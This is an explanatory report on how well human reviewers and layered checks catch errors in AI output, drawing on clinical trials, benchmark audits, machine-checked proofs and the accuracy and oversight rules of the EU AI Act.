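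*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments on many kinds of task, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two working alone. The results varied with the task and with whether people or the AI were better at it. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers' business school, combinations had better prospects in creative work, such as writing, and where people alone outperformed the AI.

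Clark (2024) reports in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* that giving people the final decision lowered accuracy on tasks where people alone did worse than the AI. Clark summarises this with the phrase "Poor Performers Make Poor Supervisors". One such task was detecting fake reviews, where an AI system alone was right 73% of the time.

AI assistance can still make people more accurate. In the example above, a reviewer who would get 800 cases right alone gets 885 right with the AI's help. The combination is more accurate than the person alone but less accurate than the AI alone. Spitzer and colleagues found the same order among their radiologists. An organisation therefore has to decide which comparison matters. If the law or professional rules require a human decision, it needs to know whether AI helps the person who makes it. If the organisation could let the system decide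 alone, it needs to know whether the reviewer prevents more harm than they cause.

Average accuracy isn't enough to answer that question either. The 30 corrected errors might include several missed cancers, while most of the 95 correct answers changed to wrong ones might lead only to an extra scan. The experiments available to Vaccaro and colleagues also predate most products built on language models, so the average result isn't a forecast for a particular clinic or office.

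### Ways to strengthen review

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer.** A reviewer who first records their own answer can compare it with the AI's output. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 doctors diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases. They diagnosed each patient first without AI, again after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and a final time after reading its reasoning. Less experienced doctors improved, but specialists did not improve significantly. When the suggestions didn't include the right diagnosis, the doctors' performance often stayed the same or fell.

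Recording a diagnosis first therefore didn't stop wrong advice from misleading some of them. It's unclear whether it helped at all, because no group saw the suggestions first. Recording a diagnosis first may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnoses when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but made little difference when doctors saw them afterwards.

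A recorded first answer also shows when and why people change their minds. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI output showed something they had overlooked, others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason. A supervisor who sees many changes in confidence alone has reason to suspect that the second look adds little.

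The trial in Pakistan shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course on AI. All 44 participants had taken the course, so the trial can't show that it was useless. Knowledge of the subject may protect people better than knowledge of AI. The Turkish residents who resisted wrong estimates had completed a rotation in breast imaging, but they also had more years of general training, so the rotation may not be the cause.

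A more targeted aid did help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training consulted ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained inserted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because the three rating models didn't write the inserted errors, they may have recognised them more easily than they would recognise mistakes that language models tend to share. A hospital should test such a signal on errors its system actually makes before relying on it.

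**Seeded errors.** An organisation can insert known errors into the work that reviewers see, then remove any the reviewers miss before anyone acts on them. Airports similarly use software to add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. With seeding, reviewers encounter errors more often and get feedback. Researchers in several of the trials above inserted errors to measure overreliance, not to reduce it, so it remains unclear whether regular seeding would reduce it.

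Seeding errors may be worth the effort for the measurement alone. Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%, and find 90 real ones in the same period. If the real errors are equally hard to spot, there were about 150, and 60 got through. Without seeding, the office would know only about the 90. The estimate is rough, since 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true detection rate between about 46% and 72%. It will also be too optimistic if the seeded errors are more obvious than the real ones.

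A second reviewer helps only to the extent that they catch errors the first one misses. In the eye-tracking experiment, readers overlooked 61% of the cancers that the AI missed when they used the AI, and 29% when they read without it. If misses were independent, two readers who both used the AI would both overlook 37% of these cancers (0.61 × 0.61), compared with 18% if one of them read without it (0.61 × 0.29). Both figures are probably too low, because some cancers are hard for everyone to spot and real misses are therefore rarely independent. But the comparison suggests hiding the AI's output and the first reader's verdict from the second reader. Adding reviewers also achieves little if none of them opens the sources, as with the Chicago brief.

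An office that makes 10,000 benefit decisions a year and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly must find 2,500 hours for review, which is more than one full-time job. If it has only 500 hours, it can give every draft three minutes or give 2,000 of them a full check. Full checks are more useful if the office can tell which drafts are riskiest, but nobody will then review the other 8,000. There is little direct evidence on workload. In the Spanish trial, the AI appeared to help doctors less when they had held more consultations in the previous two hours, but this could be chance. The AI also lengthened consultations by about 35 seconds, or 11%, so a clinic that adds AI without allowing more time may create the pressure that weakens review.

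### Whether review mainly shifts blame

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that review often protects institutions more than the public. He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do what most of these policies expect. In his view, the policies also create a false sense of security, make it easier to adopt faulty systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility by pointing to the person who approved the decision.

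Liability law can put a person who reviews AI output in a difficult position. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that a doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. According to a September 2026 opinion article cited in the review, the body that handles negligence claims for England's health service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

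The experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers who have little expertise and no practical way to check an output, but review sometimes works. Very experienced readers ignored false aneurysm marks, advanced residents overruled wrong risk estimates, and safety officials at Baltimore County's schools recognised a bag of Doritos within two minutes. In each case, the reviewers could compare the output with evidence in front of them.

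The same condition may explain why AI advice has helped more in finding lesions than in open-ended diagnosis. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor can check a mark by looking at that spot, whereas checking a written diagnosis can take nearly as much thought as making one. Sánchez's review proposes this explanation but notes that no trial has tested it.

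Assigning review to specific people who have time for it may also help. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, describe a system in 19 US hospitals that calculated each patient's risk of deterioration every hour and sent the scores to nurses working remotely. After an alert, patients were 16% less likely to die within 30 days than comparable patients in hospitals that didn't yet have the system. The researchers didn't assign hospitals at random, and the comparison covers the whole programme, so it can't show how much the nurses' review contributed.

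Good reviewers may also lose their skill if they rely on AI every day. Doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced AI assistance for other procedures, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared three-month periods before and after the change, so a different mix of patients could explain the drop. If reviewers do lose skill, an organisation that tests them only once will overestimate how many errors they catch later.

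Green proposes requiring an agency to show that its form of human oversight works before it adopts an algorithm, and to make that evidence public. One way to produce the evidence is to plant errors in the algorithm's output. A benefits office could test its caseworkers this way each year at their normal workload, then publish the share of planted errors they catch and the share of correct decisions they wrongly change.

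## Workflows whose results can be verified, and how checks combine

Planting errors shows how many mistakes caseworkers miss, but doesn't make a wrong draft easier to recognise. That requires a verifiable workflow, in which people or software compare each result with something outside the AI system, such as a source document, a set of tests or the rules of logic. Every comparison relies on a specification of what counts as a right result. If the specification is wrong, a wrong result can pass the check.

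### Splitting a decision into steps that software can check

Suppose a benefits office asks a language model to read an application and state how much housing support the applicant should get. If the model answers "$412 a month", a caseworker can check the figure only by redoing the work. The office could instead limit the model to extracting facts and leave the rest to ordinary software:

1. The model fills in a form with the applicant's income, rent and household size, and copies the passage that supports each value.
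2. A program searches the file for each copied passage and displays it next to the value.
3. Another program rejects impossible values, such as a birth date in the future.
4. A caseworker approves the values, and a calculator applies the benefit formula to them.

If the calculator works, it correctly applies the formula to the approved values. The payment will still be wrong if the income is wrong, or if the law changed and nobody updated the formula. An outdated formula is more dangerous than a wrong income because it affects every applicant and no individual file looks odd.

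A matching passage proves only that the text is in the file. A payslip may list pay before and after tax, and the model may copy the wrong row. The link to the passage lets a caseworker notice this error in seconds, but it doesn't reveal a second payslip that the model skipped. To catch omissions, the office could require the model to list every document in the file, then compare the list with a separate count of the documents.

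Rules about values are weaker still, since a possible value can easily be wrong. A $50,000 limit on monthly income catches the error when a lost decimal point turns $2,150.00 into $215,000, but not when swapped digits turn it into $2,510. Rules can also reject correct values. For example, an applicant's rent may really exceed her income, so the office should have a person review values that are unusual but possible.

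Even simple rules can help a great deal in the situations they cover. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a system without AI at Penda Health, a clinic network in Nairobi, Kenya. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added reminders for some common conditions to its electronic records. Within a year, its clinicians followed national guidelines over 90% of the time, compared with a national baseline of 40%. Penda was making other improvements at the same time, so the rules don't account for all of the difference. They also covered too few situations, and clinicians continued to make many errors in diagnosis and treatment.

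### Program tests

An office may also use AI to write software, such as the benefit calculator itself. Programmers check software by running it on inputs whose correct outputs they know. Passing shows only that the program handles those inputs correctly, so a calculator that passes tests for households of one to six people may still fail for a household of seven.

The tests can also be wrong. If a programmer bases them on last year's benefit rates, they will reject a correct calculator and accept an outdated one.

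SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, shows how hard it is to write good tests. In each of its 500 problems, a model must fix a real fault in public software, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem and found that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws that could make correct solutions fail. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set.

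In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so programs that did the same job under another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three.

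A model can also pass such a test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting missing from the problem description, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes.

The audit provides little evidence about tests that accept wrong solutions, which are the greater danger in high-stakes use. OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, which probably excluded those with overly lenient tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

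### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, not just the few chosen for a test. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how the company Axiom uses Lean. Researchers enter a problem in ordinary language, and an AI model translates it into Lean and develops a proof. A separate checker then checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow, no matter how convincing the model's explanation sounds.

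If the checker works, a pass guarantees that the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. However, the translation into Lean can be wrong. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets a balance fall below zero, and a programmer represents balances with Lean's natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). For these numbers, Lean defines 30 − 50 as 0. The proof is then trivial and correct, but a real customer who withdraws $50 from an account with $30 owes the bank $20. Someone who understands both banking and Lean has to read the formal statement, but not the proof.

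On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, selected from its work on about 4,000 problems. The company warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that point.

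The withdrawals don't provide an error rate, because specialists had had only a day to read hundreds of manuscripts. For most of the main results, finding errors still depends on such specialists. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems earlier in 2026, and that experts found a mistake in an attempt the company had been confident about. For the ten later results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company helped to formalise the proofs in Lean.

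Even a correct proof of the right statement may be less of an achievement than it seems, and Lean cannot check whether its ideas are new. According to Scientific American, the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Proofs could verify a benefit formula or the arithmetic in a drug-dose calculator. But nobody can write a formal definition of the right diagnosis for a patient with chest pain, so clinics must combine several weaker checks.

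### AI Consult in Kenya

After its rule-based reminders, Penda introduced AI Consult, which reviews clinicians' work during a visit. Whenever a clinician moves on from an important field in the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, software sends the record to GPT-4o. A green tick means GPT-4o flagged no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice the clinician may open. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician still makes all the decisions.

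Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly chose which clinicians would have the tool, 57 with and 49 without, and together they handled almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the written records of 5,666 visits. After a month of familiarisation, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

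Many errors remained. The published figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%, and diagnostic errors from about 35% to 29%. These rates depend on the judgments of a strict panel, whose members often disagreed about whether a record contained an error. The table shows how the error rates varied with the tool's last signal. It includes visits by clinicians who had no access to the tool, which ran unseen in the background.

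| Last signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours were informative, but a clinician who took green to mean "correct" would have been wrong about a third of treatment plans.

Displaying alerts was not enough to change what clinicians did. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see it. The reduction in treatment errors in the first month was only 4%, which could be chance. Penda then appointed colleagues as coaches and told clinicians how they compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

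OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and helped write it. An independent team led a later randomised trial, although some Penda staff took part. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They measured treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

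Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore showed no clear benefit, though a modest one is still possible. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a difference harder to detect.

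Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's written records. Both studies therefore found better records, but neither found a significant improvement in how patients fared.

The trial also suggests that the workflow lost its effect when clinicians did not fully follow the alerts. Experts judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be somewhat or clearly unsafe. Clinicians followed 20% of the alerts fully and 57% partly. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 72% of cases. Nobody rewarded clinicians for acting on alerts or required them to.

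### AI-supported breast screening in Sweden

AI can also be used to set how much human attention each case receives. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI system's findings.

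Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to this workflow and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. These cancers are a good measure of residual error because every check in the workflow missed them.

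epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The plausible range for the difference runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI workflow was not worse by more than a set margin, and the workflow met that standard. The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. Screening detected a significantly larger share of all cancers with AI (80.5%) than without it (73.8%).

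*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that the workflow also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms. The trial compared complete workflows, so it can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of showing radiologists the AI's findings.

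However, sorting by AI score does not select every cancer for a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of the software on past mammograms from Norway, and each gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. Under the MASAI rule, the other 55% would have had a single reader.

A second reader might also have missed many of these cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 women in Switzerland who later had interval cancers. The radiologists still saw no abnormality in 82 cases (69%). Reducing these errors may require a different kind of examination or more frequent screening.

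### Counting the errors that remain

In an invented example of combined checks, an office processes 10,000 documents, of which 200 contain a serious error. A filter based on the AI system's confidence flags 2,000 documents, which contain 140 of the errors. Reviewers read the flagged documents and catch 112 of those errors, or 80%. They overlook 28, and another 60 are in documents that nobody reads, so 88 errors remain.

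The office then considers a further check on all the documents, or having people review everything.

| Workflow | Serious errors left |
|---|---|
| No checks | 200 |
| Filter, then review of 2,000 flagged documents | 88 |
| The same, plus a check that catches half of the remaining errors | 44 |
| The same, plus a check that misses the same errors | 88 |
| Review of all 10,000 documents, with reviewers catching 80% of errors | 40 |
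| Review of all 10,000 documents, with reviewers catching 50% of errors | 100 |

For the workflows with a filter, the calculation is

errors left = E × (1 − f × c) × m

where E is the number of errors at the start, f is the share of them that the filter flags, and c is the share of flagged errors that reviewers catch. The last factor, m, is the share of the remaining errors that the further check misses. With an independent check, this gives 200 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) × 0.5 = 44.

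The formula helps find the weakest part of a workflow. Perfect reviewers would still leave the 60 errors that the filter didn't flag. With a better filter that flagged 180 of the errors, the same imperfect reviewers would leave 56. Full review does better than the original filter only if reviewers catch more than 56% of errors, which they may not do if the extra volume makes them less attentive.

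A real office doesn't know these numbers in advance. If its staff read only flagged documents, they won't find the 60 errors in the rest, so the office also needs to check a random sample of unflagged documents. A sample of 400 should contain about three errors, which would suggest 60 among the 8,000 unflagged documents. But three errors are also compatible with a true number between about 12 and 175, so the office should keep sampling.

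### Checks that fail together

A vendor might truthfully say that its checker catches half of all serious errors. That doesn't mean it will catch half of the 88 that the filter and reviewers left behind, because those may be harder to spot. If m₁ and m₂ are the shares of all errors that each of two checks misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

share that both miss = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

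In the example, m₁ is 0.44 and m₂ is 0.5. With no correlation, 22% of the 200 errors, or 44, get past both checks. In the test of six companies' models on financial documents, the models' failures had an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 after regrading. With those correlations, 65 or 54 errors, respectively, would get past both checks. This is only an illustration because the test was small and did not involve human reviewers. But it shows that using a second model from another company doesn't make a check independent.

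The first Penda study gives another reason for caution about using AI to check AI. Korom and colleagues had both doctors and two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records. AI Consult reduced treatment errors by 13% according to the doctors' ratings, but by 22% and 19% according to the models'. The models agreed with the doctors at least as well as the doctors agreed with one another, so they weren't simply poor raters. The researchers suggest that clinicians who used an AI tool may have learned to write records that AI models rate highly.

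Two checks can also fail together because they rely on the same incomplete information. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this kind of workflow in two Nigerian clinics (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Doctors then examined the same patients. For the 491 visits after the team fixed a labelling fault, the doctors compared both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

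The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read only the written notes, including the examining doctor's, preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The language model had received only what the health worker wrote down, so it could not catch symptoms the health worker had missed. When the researchers gave the model the symptoms that the doctors had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the doctors'.

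The health workers did little to filter the advice. They followed about a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at choosing those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

The best second check therefore uses different evidence. A laboratory result can contradict both a clinician and a model that has read the clinician's notes. A benefits office can check the income on a form against tax records instead of asking another model to read the same payslip. Where only one source of evidence exists, keeping the judgments separate can still help. In the ScreenTrustCAD study of breast screening, radiologists read mammograms without seeing the AI's results. Cases with an AI score above a set limit went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement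 did better than conventional reading.

Even separate checks will miss an error if they all rely on the same wrong specification. If the model, the program tests and the caseworker's manual all use last year's income limit, a wrong decision will pass all three.

### Cost and delay

If a careful review takes five minutes, reading the 2,000 flagged documents takes 167 hours, or about one and a half hours for each error caught. Reading all 10,000 takes 833 hours. The extra 667 hours catch 48 more errors, which is about 14 hours per error. At $40 an hour, each additional error caught costs $556, a reasonable price if a serious error could lead to someone losing their home. But if the reviewers' catch rate drops to 50% when they read everything, the office pays for the same extra hours and misses 12 more errors than it would with the filter.

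Running another automated check costs little by comparison. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues calculated that the language model cost $0.04 per patient. At that price, checking 10,000 documents would cost $400. False alarms are the larger expense. If the check wrongly flags 3% of the 9,800 correct documents, staff spend about 25 hours on 294 needless reviews. The check is well worth that time if it also finds 44 serious errors, but not if it misses the same errors as the filter and the reviewers.

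Reviews also cause delays. Five reviewers who each work 30 hours a week need just over a week to check the flagged documents and five and a half weeks to check every document. In the first Penda study, the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. In the later trial it was 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may depend on how an organisation uses the tool.

A check has to finish before someone acts on the result. Penda first considered running AI Consult when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the treatment, and they found it awkward to change their advice. Penda moved the check earlier in the visit. It also prioritized speed over the stronger reasoning of slower models and cut the average response time to under three seconds.

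If a case can't wait, an office can sometimes act provisionally. For example, it could run the automatic checks at once, pay an applicant who is about to lose her home, and complete the human review within a month. This makes sense for a payment the office can later correct, but not for an operation or a deportation.

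## The accuracy requirement in the EU AI Act

An office has reason to accept more errors when reducing them adds cost and delay. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a minimum accuracy for some AI systems but doesn't state it as a number.

The minimum applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which leaves out some systems in high-stakes use. High-risk systems include medical devices that need an outside safety assessment, and systems for listed purposes, such as deciding who gets public benefits, selecting job applicants or helping judges research the law. Tools that help lawyers write briefs are not on the list. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A general chatbot is therefore not high-risk just because a caseworker could ask it about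 a benefit claim. But an organisation that gives a chatbot a listed purpose can take on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to "achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must also declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

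The Act uses the word "accuracy" more broadly than is usual in machine learning, where it means the share of answers that are right. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines it as a system's ability to perform the task it was built for, and warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy. EU data protection law also has an accuracy principle, but it concerns personal data rather than system performance.

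The decision is a request to two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for the Act. The accuracy standard must require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and accuracy levels, taking into account the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The decision sets no numerical accuracy level, but it allows specific metrics and levels for certain kinds of system where justified.

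Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, not zero errors. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on the state of the art. The Commission defines the state of the art as proven capability that the field accepts as good practice, not the latest experimental research. The required level can therefore rise as ordinary products improve.

### Data sets "free of errors"

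Article 10 of the Commission's 2021 draft required training, validation and testing data sets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". Taken literally, this would have made a single wrong label among a million medical images a breach of the law, and doctors often disagree about which label is right.

Article 10 of the final text requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete in view of the intended purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other paragraphs of the article but did not change this requirement.

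Even the 2021 wording would not have required a system that never errs, because a model trained on flawless data can still give wrong answers. The weaker duty remains useful, particularly for test data, because wrong reference answers distort the measured error rate.

### When 99.8% accuracy is worthless

The Act sets no numerical accuracy threshold, so providers have to decide how to measure accuracy and how much is enough. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) divides this into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them on representative data, and what threshold to set. It argues that each choice involves a value judgment about which errors matter.

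Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of software that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photos of moles. One such app advertised 99.8% accuracy. They point out that melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program could score about as well by never detecting it. They don't claim that the app works this way.

Suppose 100,000 people have their moles checked and 200 of them have melanoma. The table compares a program that always answers "no melanoma" with two imaginary detectors.

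| | Always "no" | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma cases found, out of 200 | 0 | 160 | 190 |
| Healthy people flagged, out of 99,800 | 0 | 998 | 9,980 |
| Accuracy (share of all answers that are right) | 99.8% | 99.0% | 90.0% |
| Recall (share of melanoma cases found) | 0% | 80% | 95% |
| Precision (share of flagged people who have melanoma) | – | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 89.5% | 92.5% |

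The program that always answers "no" is the most accurate of the three, and 99.8% of its all-clears are right, yet it misses all 200 people with melanoma. Detector Y makes about 50 times as many errors, but nearly all of them are false alarms, and it finds 190 people who need treatment.

Balanced accuracy shows that the program is useless, however few people have melanoma, because it averages the share of melanoma cases found and the share of healthy people cleared. But it doesn't show whether Detector X or Detector Y is better, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a melanoma than to raise a false alarm.

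### Balancing the metrics

One way to decide is to count each missed melanoma as U false alarms. Detector X then has a penalty of 40U + 998, and Detector Y has a penalty of 10U + 9,980. Detector Y is better if

30U > 8,982, or U > 299

A provider that considers a missed melanoma 100 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose Detector X, while one that considers it 500 times as bad should choose Detector Y. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that using any such factor requires weighing a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, which some people reject on ethical grounds.

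Many common metrics make this judgment without stating it. The F-score combines precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

A higher β gives recall more weight. With β = 2, a common choice among analysts when recall matters more, Detector X scores 0.41 and Detector Y scores 0.09. Detector Y scores higher only when β exceeds about 15. A provider could therefore choose β = 2 to favour finding cancers and still select Detector X, which misses four times as many as Detector Y. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that the effect of β is hard to predict, and that an auditor would struggle to tell afterwards which values a combined score contains.

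They see advantages in reporting each metric separately, because this shows an auditor or a hospital what kinds of errors to expect. The provider then has to set a minimum for each metric, so it still has to decide which errors matter most.

### Measuring on representative data

Rare diseases also make the measurements uncertain. A test on 10,000 people from the same population would include only about 20 with melanoma. If a detector found 19 of the 20, its measured recall would be 95%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to nearly 100%. If only two of the 20 belonged to a particular ethnic group, the test would provide almost no evidence of how well the detector worked for that group.

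Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics, such as sex or diagnosis, the same in the training and test data. This becomes difficult when many characteristics matter, which can include the type of camera. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but very few Black women, so poor performance for them may go unnoticed.

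A similar conflict arises when a data set contains several photos of the same patient. Keeping all of a patient's photos on one side of the split gives a better estimate of how the detector will do with new patients, but makes it harder to balance the characteristics of the photos.

Developers often estimate the uncertainty in a score by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new test sets from the existing data and seeing how much the score varies. Bootstrapping can't make up for patients who are missing from the data.

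### Setting the threshold

Finally, the provider has to decide what score is good enough. It could compare the system with people, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average doctor or the best one. The right standard may depend on the system's role. They argue that a detector that replaces dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform dermatologists, while one that supports family doctors may not need to be as good. For an entirely new use, there may be no human performance to compare the system with.

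The provider must also decide how to treat uncertainty. If it requires a recall of at least 90%, the detector that found 19 of 20 melanomas passes on its measured recall, 95%, but fails on the lower end of the plausible range, 75%. Article 15 doesn't specify which figure to use, or whether a system has to pass for every group of patients.

### Average accuracy and individual cases

Average accuracy can also hide decisions that are close to arbitrary. Suppose two models each decide 950 of the same 1,000 job applications correctly, but make their 50 errors on different applicants. They then disagree about 100 people. The provider could have chosen either model based on average accuracy, and each of those 100 people would have received the opposite decision if it had chosen the other.

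*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers retrain their model with different starting values, settings or versions of the data, keep the models with similar overall accuracy, and measure how much they disagree about each person. The provider would then give this information to the organisation using the system, which could have staff examine the cases where the models disagree.

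They argue that this would help providers comply with the Act, because its rules on technical documentation and instructions mention performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". That phrase may not mean individual applicants. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat the documentation rule as a duty to report results for subgroups. This reading is more natural, since a provider can't know in advance who will apply for a job.

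The proposal is useful even if the law doesn't require it. But as with repeated answers from a single model, agreement doesn't prove that a result is right. Retraining is also impractical for a company that builds its product on another company's language model.

### Disclosure and human oversight

Article 13 requires instructions for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, on what accuracy to expect and which known or foreseeable circumstances could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe performance for specific persons or groups. A hospital could learn from them that a provider had tested its detector mainly on light skin, but the provider gives the instructions to the hospital, not to the patient.

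Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

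These duties address several of the reasons reviewers fail, particularly a lack of authority. But the trial with AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that awareness of automation bias is weak protection, and Article 14 doesn't set the share of errors reviewers must catch. The 2026 amendments also softened the Act's general duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

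A provider can't avoid the accuracy requirement by adding a human reviewer. Mondaq reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't change whether a system is high-risk.

### Dates and standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the rules because standards and national authorities were late.

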